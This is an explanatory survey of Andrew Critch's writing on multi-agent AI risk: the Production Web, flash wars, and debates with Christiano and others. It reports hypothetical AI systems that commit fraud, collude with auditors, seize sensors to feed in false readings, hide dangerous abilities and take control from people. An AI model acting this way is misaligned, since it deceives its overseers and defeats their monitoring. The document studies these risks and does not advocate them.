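In a multi/single case, a committee might oversee one powerful system. Critch and Krueger cite Critch's theorem when discussing the research direction closest to it, finding plans that people will accept when they can't resolve their disagreements. The theorem leaves open the problem that Alice and Bob can gain by misreporting their beliefs about the cake. To address this, Critch and Krueger suggest looking for rules like those of certain auctions, in which honest bidders never regret their bids, and letting principals give the system information that they keep from one another.

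They also see a danger in success, because people have less reason to find out who is right if a system can always find a plan that suits their different beliefs. A related research direction avoids this by trying to resolve the disagreement itself. For example, two teams might each believe that they would win a race to build a powerful system. If a trusted service helped them agree on the likely winner, they could merge and give that team slightly more influence.

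Driverless cars in traffic are a multi/multi case. When two of them meet, each has to protect its own passenger and respect the other car, and thousands of them together have to avoid causing traffic jams. For this case, Critch and Krueger propose studying human-compatible equilibria, stable outcomes in which the people are still there. In their example of what can go wrong, Alice hires a firm to improve the layout of her business blog so that it ranks higher in search results. Her competitors do the same, so she hands over the headlines as well. She has a good reason for each step, but eventually the firm writes every post. A program equilibrium guarantees only that no designer gains by switching programs, so people can still drop out in this way.

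### Prepotence in place of superintelligence

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

The more familiar term is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger avoid it because a system could be dangerous without being good at everything. It might only need to outdo the world's scientists and engineers, copy itself faster than people can respond, or persuade nations to hand over their resources. A virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than it, because it only has to get past the immune system.

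They also thought that Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable depended on it being roughly a rational agent with goals. Their own definition of an AI system covers any collection of automated decision-makers, even if rival companies built them and they compete with one another. So an economy of automated companies could be prepotent even if nothing in it was pursuing that result.

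The drawback of the definition is that nobody can safely test for prepotence by deploying a system and trying to stop it. Critch and Krueger suggest studying simpler contests, for instance to find out how much faster one program must learn than another to always win. They admit that such experiments might produce systems that are good at dominating others.

Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent systems are dangerous because people need particular air, water, food and temperatures, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill everybody, just as most planets would. They conclude that a prepotent system is likely to be fatal if nobody tries to make it safe. That condition matters because developers don't pick systems at random, and even a careless company wants its customers to stay alive. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger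 depends on how much coordinated effort people make, but they don't estimate how much would be enough.

### Risks that come from interaction

Critch and Krueger list five ways in which people could deploy a prepotent system that humanity can't survive. In four of them, one team builds the system. The team may not realise that the system is prepotent, may not realise that it is misaligned, may lose control of its release, or may release it on purpose.

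In the fifth case, no single team is responsible. Suppose one group deploys a system that manages machine learning projects and is harmless only because it lacks some key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and the system finds it and uses it. Each group might have judged its own product correctly, but neither was checking what the two could do together. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic incentives.

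They also describe social conditions that make these events more likely. A development race, for example, makes all five more likely. Teams in a hurry check less and guard their systems less well, and a military group that is about to lose might deploy its system deliberately. Critch had hoped to prevent such races by making it more attractive to share an agent.

Economic displacement begins when automated companies outcompete those run by people. If such companies spread from finance and manufacturing into mining and forestry, they could eventually supply one another with everything they need. People would then have nothing to trade for influence over them, and the companies' waste and use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable. Critch later worked out this scenario in more detail.

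Enfeeblement means that people lose physical or mental abilities because machines do their work. They may then mismanage dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking abilities such as attention span, literacy and numeracy to detect any decline. They concede that most research on how the internet affects health has been observational, so it is hard to tell what causes what.

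A fourth condition is that people may become unable to discuss the danger sensibly, for instance because it has become partisan or there have been too many false alarms.

In displacement and enfeeblement, every AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

### Would solving single/single delegation be enough?

Suppose a company learns how to build a powerful AI system that reliably does what its user wants. Outsiders will want to share control of it. The founders may disagree about how to use it, now that so much depends on it. The company can make money by selling copies, and its rivals will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger conclude that a single/single solution will soon create a multi/multi situation, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis.

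They therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on one person and one system will help researchers understand many people and many systems. But the same research may do harm if companies sell the resulting systems before anyone understands how they will interact. Their example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause a crash that no firm had planned.

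They also give reasons for optimism. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed a treaty to ban their production. Engineers agreed on the basic protocols of the internet through a body with no formal hierarchy. If people can coordinate like this without special technology, they might also be able to manage many obedient AI systems.

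The ozone treaty took 14 years, though, and AI may not allow that much time. Critch and Krueger ask us to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Such a person could do 14 years of thinking in about five days. Pollution and attempts to seize power might speed up accordingly. Diplomacy might too, if some of the faster thinkers were diplomats, but the thought experiment doesn't show whether it would keep up, and Critch and Krueger don't claim to know. They conclude that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation before the world needs it, and they present this as a value judgement.

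Critch's prediction in the Future of Life Institute interview, that companies would do much of the single/single work unaided, is convincing for failures that customers notice but less so for systems that hide what they can do. Critch and Krueger warn that a selection process may favour systems that conceal abilities people would consider dangerous. If developers discard every system that shows such an ability, some of those they keep may have it without showing it. Such a system could sell very well until something went wrong. So companies may solve the everyday problems but leave unsolved much of what could cause extinction. This weakens Critch's reason for working on other things, but not the multiplicity thesis, which assumes that somebody has solved single/single delegation.

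### Critch's scores for ten research fields

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (November 2020) gave ten existing research fields scores out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. He called the scores entirely subjective. Helpfulness is how much new work in the field would reduce extinction-scale risks, considering who is likely to use the results. Educational value is how much someone worried about those risks would learn from the field. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks the world needs, so a fashionable field can still score high. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030. He also added cases with zero people, for research on AI systems that doesn't consider whom they serve.

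| Field | Case | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to conditions unlike those in training | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (agents that learn together by trial and error) | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
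| Avoiding side effects | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (making AI reasoning understandable) | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions, such as voting) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability (holding people and companies responsible for their AI systems) | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

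Critch gave preference learning a 1 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers and sell them things. He thought alignment research in general would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave less time for international treaties. He knew this would be unpopular on the Alignment Forum website, and he explained where the worry came from. In 2011, after a presentation by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he decided that deep learning would take off and that the world would need a lot of alignment research. AI researchers told him it was too soon to think about this. Now he thought alignment itself was about to take off, and alignment researchers were saying it was too soon to think about how AI systems should fit into society.

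Agent foundations, MIRI's programme and Critch's own earlier field, scores 3 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value, the highest educational score in the table. Critch used a calculation to explain why the basics matter. Suppose people carry out an AI-related operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic. To be just 55 percent sure that nothing goes wrong, they need to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each operation, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. That would require understanding agents very well, but the same understanding could help advertisers control public opinion, or help somebody build a powerful decision-making system with the wrong goals.

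He therefore advised researchers to apply what they learn from agent foundations to interpretability, fairness, social choice and accountability. He argued for interpretability partly by citing his earlier research on agents to show that institutions can cooperate more easily if they can see into one another. He also estimated that MIRI had made about half of the world's progress in agent foundations. He still thought the field was valuable and too few people worked on it, but he no longer expected its theorems to do much good by themselves.

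Critch and Krueger likewise warned in their 2020 report that research on open-source games could do harm if it helped AI systems coordinate with one another before people had good ways to coordinate with them. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score for a similar reason. He expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines, and even research on cooperation might help those machines cooperate in ways that exclude people.

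Social choice and accountability score highly because they can help with what Critch calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures on companies, for instance to make AI fair or to prevent it from causing extinction. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary algorithms are still ten years of research away. Critch wanted researchers to guess what the public would demand in ten to thirty years and start publishing solutions, without exaggerating how complete the solutions were.

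Critch used the drug industry as his example of accountability. A drug company can't just create a dangerous virus and promise to be careful with it. It must get certified, follow standard safety rules and accept outside audits. Critch wrote in 2020 that nothing like this applied to a technology company experimenting with powerful AI in private.

### Christiano's and Filan's objections

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2014 cooperation paper, disagreed in the comments under Critch's post. One of his objections concerned how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company scores a system's reliability and speed and releases it when the two scores add up to 12. Reliability is stuck at 5, and speed is now 5 and rises by 1 a year, so the company will release the system in two years, with a reliability of 5 and a speed of 7. If new research raises reliability to 6, the company will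 release the system in one year, with a score of 6 for each, so the released system will be more reliable than it would have been without the research.

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that we can treat it as the only factor. If the company waits until reliability reaches 7, better research leads to an earlier release of an equally reliable system. The research brings the release forward on either model, but the models differ on whether the public also gets a safer product. That depends on how companies behave, which may differ between a chatbot and a medical device.

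Christiano also restated the standard case for alignment research. AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than people. This is less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying to do. He asked which step Critch rejected. He also objected to Critch's suggestion that using aligned AI to make the world safer amounts to taking over the world, arguing that aligned systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements.

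He then challenged the step from single/single to multi/multi. He argued that if we can align a system with one person, we can use the same methods to align it with a firm or government, which already has ways of settling its members' disagreements. AI systems that represent individuals can also deal with one another in markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that institutions would have to improve, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them.

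Critch answered that giving everybody a powerful, obedient AI system lets each person do more, which may only bring a bad outcome sooner. A system also has to fit into society, so outsiders need to see what it is doing and recognise that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, they will fight over it. By then, he thought the largest share of the risk to humanity's survival came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

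Christiano's suggestion about firms shows that the four cases partly depend on how we count. If a company's AI system treats the company as one person, the case is single/single, but the shareholders still disagree, now within the company. Existing company law may handle their disagreements well enough. Christiano and Critch disagree about whether it still will when every shareholder has a capable AI adviser, and that question can't be answered by classifying the case.

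Daniel Filan, who interviewed Critch about the 2017 theorem, raised a different objection to the scores for accountability. He thought Critch wrote as if demands for accountability were usually good, when many are unjust or useless. For example, established companies sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. Filan also objected to Critch's praise for the European Union's data protection law as a first step in humanity's bargaining with technology companies, because the EU's interests differ from those of Europeans. Critch replied that he valued the law because it started a process that gives governments a say in what companies' systems may infer about people. Filan accepted that letting outsiders make demands on AI companies would probably reduce the risk of extinction, since almost everyone wants to survive and insiders may be biased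 about how dangerous their product is.

### What has happened to these fields since

Critch's forecasts run to 2030, and the one for preference learning already looks right. Training on people's ratings of a system's answers became a standard part of building a chatbot after the success of ChatGPT in late 2022. His forecast for interpretability also seems on course, because several leading AI companies now have their own interpretability teams.

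Critch expected neglect to disappear completely in only two fields, preference learning and multi-agent reinforcement learning. He also predicted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not become more concerned with the public interest. A month after his post, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which calls for research on how AI can help people and machines cooperate. They grouped the necessary abilities into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. More than four years later, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, still described the risks from many interacting agents as under-explored. They distinguish miscoordination between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people don't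 want them to. Collusion resembles Critch's worry about machines that cooperate too well. People who work on a subject have some reason to say that it needs more attention, but the description of these risks as under-explored fits his prediction that the techniques would advance faster than work on their social effects.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose using computational social choice to combine the judgements of people who rate a chatbot's answers, since those people often disagree. Preference learning therefore becomes a multi/single problem as soon as two people rate the same system. Critch gave preference learning 1 for helpfulness, one of his lowest scores, but a company could improve it by making good use of computational social choice, to which he gave 7, one of his highest.

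Accountability has advanced mainly through law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. This partly achieves what Critch wanted, but his neglect scores measure technical progress, and requiring developers to assess risks doesn't give them a reliable way to do it.

Critch returned to the argument in June 2024 in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*. He argued that no technical field, including AI safety and alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people use its results. Researchers therefore need some idea of who will use their work and for what. This extends the distinction between research benefits and deployment benefits to every field in his table, including his favourites. Tools for holding companies accountable would also be useful to the captured regulators Filan described,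 so Critch's score of 8 for that field depends on who ends up using them.

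## Disasters with no single AI system at fault

In his 2020 post on ten research fields, Critch argued for studying many people and many AI systems together, but he gave no concrete story of how such a situation could end in extinction. He gave several in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021 with help on the central concept from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. In all of them, AI leads to human extinction, but no single person, company or AI system is the main cause. Critch calls the stories multipolar because they involve several powerful companies or countries, none of which dominates the rest.

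### A group walking to a restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a group process that stays on course no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the distracted one tries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because somebody has to lead, but it doesn't matter who, and the leader may change several times.

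Critch thinks that aligning one AI system or shutting down one company would not stop some dangerous processes involving AI, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies face. Similarly, when a group plans to eat at a restaurant, persuading everybody to eat somewhere else may be easier than keeping one member away.

Gilbert explained "agent-agnostic" using markets, where some outcomes depend more on roles, such as producer and consumer, than on who fills them. To explain such an outcome, he would check for monopolies, unions or a captured regulator before looking at what a particular firm did. Critch therefore treats preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result.

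RAAPs can also be useful. Critch thinks AI developers should learn from what social scientists call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, whose routines keep dangerous work safe even as the crew changes. He also endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market in which regulators of AI compete to find the best solutions, because it could become a process that protects society no matter who takes part.

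### The Production Web

In the first version of Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that makes software much better at planning and using language. Competing companies turn it into management assistants, and managers find that the software can run their staff directly, even settling personal conflicts. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a network that Critch calls the Production Web, which needs nothing from companies outside it.

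Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the network's workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies are doing harm. Because banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the companies have well-defended facilities and people depend on them to survive. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

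Critch tells the story four times, changing who does what each time. The fourth version is about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software and automatic contracts instead of managers.

| Version | What software takes over first | What it takes over later | How the companies pay each other | Why nobody stops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Management first** | Management | Software engineering | Digital currencies replace banks | Auditors have no paper trail |
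| **Engineering first** | Software engineering | Negotiation and management | Same as above | Same as above |
| **Banks adapt** | Management | Software engineering and banking | Banks automate themselves | Countries with loose rules boom and others copy them; a shutdown would mean civil war |
| **DAOs** | Negotiation | AI research, news, building and farming | A new digital currency | People get free homes and favourable news, and governments react slowly |

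The DAO version is much faster. There are five DAOs on day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One of them hires about 100,000 carpenters to build free houses with the help of robots. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. If every factory lasted only one day, a single factory would have about 244 million descendants after 12 days, more than one for every square kilometre of land. In Critch's story the expansion takes months, so something such as a shortage of materials would have to slow it down.

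Critch wrote all four versions to end the same way, so their shared ending is not evidence about real economies. His reason for taking the stories seriously is that if readers find them easy to imagine, it is probably because they already find the market pressure behind them realistic.

One reviewer, who considers the post among the most important on the subject, found this pressure exaggerated because in nearly every scenario a large part of the economy makes the most efficient change available at each step. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers may refuse to deal with machines. The reviewer thought Critch could fix most of these problems by working out the scenarios in more detail. Inefficient companies and reluctant customers would probably delay the Production Web, and the delay could matter a great deal if people used it to negotiate.

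### Competition as a control loop

A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whichever window somebody opens, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Critch thinks that robust processes also have some kind of control loop. In the Production Web, the loop is competition. Slow producers lose business to fast ones regardless of whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or whether banks automate or close. Someone who has found the loop can therefore predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing the order in which it will happen. Critch warns against treating the loop itself as an agent.

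Critch offers two ways to explain a disaster like this. An agent-focused explanation is that many companies and AI systems each played a significant part, though none was chiefly responsible. This suggests making sure that every agent strongly prefers a world with people in it. An agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce gradually took control away from people and eventually drove them extinct. This suggests reducing the pressure and giving companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch compares these explanations to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body correctly. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. He concedes that researchers still have to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable and what would convince companies that a new arrangement is more cooperative.

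Critch credits several people with earlier versions of the idea. In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked who keeps a system going if everybody in it hates it, and answered "Moloch", the name of a demon. In 2016 Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops being guided by human values. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote about "structural risk", which comes from the relationships between the parties rather than from an accident or a villain. Critch adds an emphasis on the loop that keeps a process running and on the fact that its participants are interchangeable. He worried that hardly anyone doing technical work on extinction from AI also did technical work on group processes.

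### Flash wars

Critch's other main story is about two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy automatically if it detects an attack. In the other, officials watch the system's output and are under public orders to annihilate the enemy if it shows an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and everybody dies. Putting people in charge of the launch makes no difference, because they are ordered to do what the machine would have done.

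Critch accepts that this is also an accident, and that more reliable systems would make it less likely. But a sensor error can end the world only because the countries distrust each other, rely on threats for deterrence and have no way to back down. If each of the two systems had a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of a false alarm that starts the war, the chance of everybody being killed within 50 years would be about 10 percent. Halving the error rate would cut this to about 5 percent. A procedure for checking an alarm with the other side would help even if the sensors never improved, because a false alarm would no longer have to lead to war.

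Critch thinks a slower war might be less likely to kill everybody, because it leaves more time for diplomacy. Such a war still could, for instance if both sides kept building deadlier robots until nobody was left.

### Why the owners would lose out

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, doubted that the Production Web was a new kind of problem. She commented under the post that its management assistants and DAOs are misaligned in the usual sense, because they don't do what their owners want. Paul Christiano, who had already argued with Critch about the value of alignment research, agreed. He asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production. He argued that such a company would also automate completely, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, because competition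 can force a company to produce a lot but doesn't determine what happens to the profits.

The details of Critch's stories give this objection some support. He writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices. In the DAO version, one organisation hides the fact that it runs a group of news sites, and armed drones visit some national leaders to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. A well-aligned system seems very unlikely to do either without asking its owners.

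Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and repeated his point that tiny failure rates add up over a million decisions. That point matters most when a single mistake is fatal, and much less when the owners can correct mistakes.

He also described how a board could lose control step by step. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so the directors can check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to skip some of them. It warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch suggests that antitrust law may be part of the reason. In this account each system follows its instructions, and the failure is in the bargaining between the boards.

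Christiano thought Critch had described a standard case of misalignment. The system keeps the directors happy with each decision while it drifts away from what they want, and eventually it won't return their property when they ask. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where this was heading. Christiano also asked what the company had to sacrifice to keep up, since it could accumulate resources as fast as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide how to use them.

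Christiano thought that preserving human values would cost very little. Suppose one owner reinvests 95 percent of their income and spends the rest, while everybody else reinvests 99 percent. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction they reinvest, the share falls by only about 31 percent, and the owner becomes almost 7,000 times richer.

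Supervision may be a bigger handicap than spending, though, because it takes human time. Suppose an automated company needs ten days of work for each major decision and the board needs one day to review it. The review makes the company about 9 percent slower. If better machines cut the work to one day, the same review halves the company's speed. If they cut it to an hour, the review makes the company 25 times slower. A company that accepts this delay will lose to one that doesn't, even though both aim to serve their owners.

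Christiano would answer that an aligned system doesn't need constant reviews to keep it from harming its owners. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement may depend on how hard it is to realign a drifting system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and Critch is right to blame the competition that made the directors skip the work. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano is right to call this a failure of alignment.

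Critch had one more reason to think that companies focused on production would win. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency makes its culture richer, and the other culture copies the group's methods to keep up. The production-focused groups in the two cultures want similar things, so they cooperate with each other more easily than the two cultures do. Critch relied on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values coordinate better than groups with mixed values.

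Christiano answered with an example about widget manufacturers in the United States and China. An American company that gives its knowledge to Chinese companies for free loses out to an American company that sells it. So competition favours companies that look after their own interests, and he saw no reason why they would become loyal to one another. Critch replied that highly automated companies would be good at finding deals that benefit both sides, such as two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less. But such deals would also benefit the companies' owners, so this doesn't explain why the owners lose out.

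The engineer Eric Drexler questioned Christiano's starting point instead. He wrote that companies already try to raise their share price, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining a rival whose shares they also own, which can leave them poorer overall. An AI system that faithfully pursued a company's present goal could therefore harm the company's owners. Christiano could still count this as a failure of alignment, because the instructions would be mistaken, but the mistake would exist before anybody installed an AI system.

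### Whether governments would step in

Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought that governments would stop the Production Web. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. So a few governments, which can also regulate the leading AI companies, could force a slowdown. Governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would tell them that the race was about to kill them too.

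Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the United States and China would avoid a race in which each gave up more and more control over its technology. Critch put the probability of extinction through such a race between two or more cultures at 10 percent or more this century, and the probability of a takeover by a single system or group at no more than about 3 percent. Both of his estimates had fallen considerably in about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the dangers and governments had put more pressure on technology companies. Shulman accepted that the two countries might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. His main, narrower claim was that the story about company boards is very hard to make plausible without an extreme failure of alignment.

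Another commenter then proposed a flash war with no disloyal machines. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be excellent strategists. The systems sincerely advise a commitment to instant retaliation, and the leaders accept. A crisis triggers both sides' commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast this. The commenter answered that leaders might trust a system's judgement about war because it had done well at other things, and that competition might rush them. This is the discussion's most convincing example of a disaster with obedient systems, though it depends on the systems being incompetent at one crucial task.

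Kosoy thought that obedient AI could also solve the bargaining problem. People could ask their aligned systems to design more cooperative ones, and a system might modify itself to be cooperative if it saw a chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research on whether this would work. It depends partly on whether the systems can do it before a race has gone too far.

To win this argument, Critch would need a detailed scenario in which owners can still give instructions and their systems report honestly, but the owners lose control anyway because supervision takes too much time or money. Christiano and Shulman would need evidence that supervision still takes little time and money when machines work much faster than people, and that governments act on honest warnings in time. Companies could provide some of this evidence by measuring how much human review of their AI systems' actions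 slows their work.

### Christiano's own story

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it some months earlier, and he noted that it was similar to Critch's in many ways. In his story, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he actually expected.

In the story, AI systems run factories, design weapons and manage investments. People soon cannot follow how the systems do this, so they judge them by results, such as popular products, rising account balances and safe cities in war games. At first some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a fraudulent scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People fix these problems by penalising any fraud discovered later and adding auditors, cameras and other sensors. These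 measures work for years, and people become richer, healthier and better educated.

A country that stopped its machines would expect to become militarily irrelevant unless its rivals stopped too, and companies and governments accept only safety measures that don't make them less competitive. Meanwhile, AI systems build and maintain the sensors, and people have in effect given them the goal that nobody ever reports a problem. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with perfect readings, and kill or stop anyone who interferes. Everything then looks fine by the measurements that people trained the machines to optimize.

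Competition is as strong in Christiano's story as in the Production Web, but he also explains why the machines turn against people, which he had found missing from Critch's story. He thought a messier outcome was also likely, in which AI systems commit fraud everywhere much earlier and society fails to cope. He acknowledged a weakness in his own story, which leaves out the large numbers of people and AI assistants who would be working on alignment during those years. He thought there was a reasonable chance that they would fail.

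Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who wrote a newsletter about alignment, thought both stories reasonably described one way things could go wrong. Critch had presented his as a failure of coordination and Christiano his as a failure of alignment, but Shah saw both failures in each story. He thought neither story would be very plausible if people solved either problem or made it much less severe, and Critch agreed.

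Shah's view fits the example of the board that needs a day for each review. Better coordination would let every company keep the reviews, and better alignment would make them less necessary. Either would help, so it makes sense to ask which is easier. Shah guessed that a typical technical researcher would do more good by working on alignment, but he thought the researcher's own interests mattered more. Critch said he wasn't trying to get anybody to stop working on alignment, but he objected that almost everyone worried about extinction from AI worked on it, and almost nobody worked on cooperation.

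### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Two years later, Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) gave the Production Web a place in a larger scheme in *TASRA*, short for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI. The delegation cases in Critch's report with Krueger had sorted problems by the number of people and AI systems. Critch and Russell now sorted harms by who was accountable for them, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. This gave them six types:

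- **Diffusion of responsibility:** many people built or used the technology, and nobody in particular is accountable for the harm.
- **Bigger than expected:** the creators didn't expect a large effect on society, for example because the system escaped from a laboratory.
- **Worse than expected:** the creators wanted a large effect, but it turned out to be harmful.
- **Willful indifference:** the creators knew about the harm but allowed it as a side effect of making money or gaining influence.
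- **Criminal weaponization:** criminals used AI to cause harm on purpose.
- **State weaponization:** governments used AI in war or against their own people.

The Production Web is one of Critch and Russell's examples of diffusion of responsibility. It fits the category because no company's managers could have prevented the outcome alone, whether or not the companies are "really" misaligned. A regulator could use this category, since the law usually looks for someone to hold responsible and nobody is responsible in this case.

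The scheme separates Critch's two kinds of story, however. A flash war seems to belong under state weaponization, because governments deliberately built and armed the systems. Critch had grouped it with the Production Web because both would continue no matter who carried out the steps. The scheme sorts disasters by accountability, which is easier to observe than a control loop but doesn't show what keeps a process going.

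### Losing influence a little at a time

David Krueger, Critch's co-author in 2020, and a different group of colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system ever trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that the economy, culture and governments have depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence in addition to their votes and purchases. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on taxes and often give less attention to their citizens. If AI replaces people as workers, soldiers and officials, most governments could end up in the same position. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people's influence in others, because companies that no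 longer need people could use their wealth to influence laws and the news. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

This partly answers Christiano's question about how companies stop serving people. Companies treat workers and customers well partly because they need them, and that reason could disappear even if every machine follows orders. Shareholders are in a stronger position because they own the company whether it needs them or not. But their ownership depends on courts and police, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to need people less too.

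Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in a comment on the paper that this kind of failure seemed implausible to him if developers could align individual systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost. He pointed to Kosoy's and Christiano's earlier replies to Critch. Someone with a loyal and capable AI adviser can ask it whether they are about to lose their influence and what to do about it.

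That reply works best for people who own something or still have a vote that counts. An adviser might correctly tell an unemployed person that they have nothing left to bargain with. When Critch mentioned that many workers already feel used by their employers, Christiano agreed that the economy serves owners and managers better than ordinary workers, but he saw this as a separate problem from companies failing their shareholders. Widespread automation could make it much worse. A few owners might keep control of obedient machines while everybody else loses their influence. Most people would then be disempowered, but this would not be the extinction that Critch described, because the owners would still want food and air.

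### Competitive pressure in 2026

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had promised to hold back even if its rivals didn't, and it withdrew the promise because they might not. The change is good evidence that competition can weaken voluntary limits, but it doesn't show that the limits would have survived without competition or that weaker limits lead to extinction.

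In September, competition pushed AI companies toward caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged to match that commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026).

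Critch had allowed for this in 2021, citing research showing that industries sometimes race to the top on safety. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for the companies than pausing, and the pledges were only weeks old at the time of writing. The companies have not made a comparable commitment to coordinate their pace, which is closer to what the boards in Critch's story would need.

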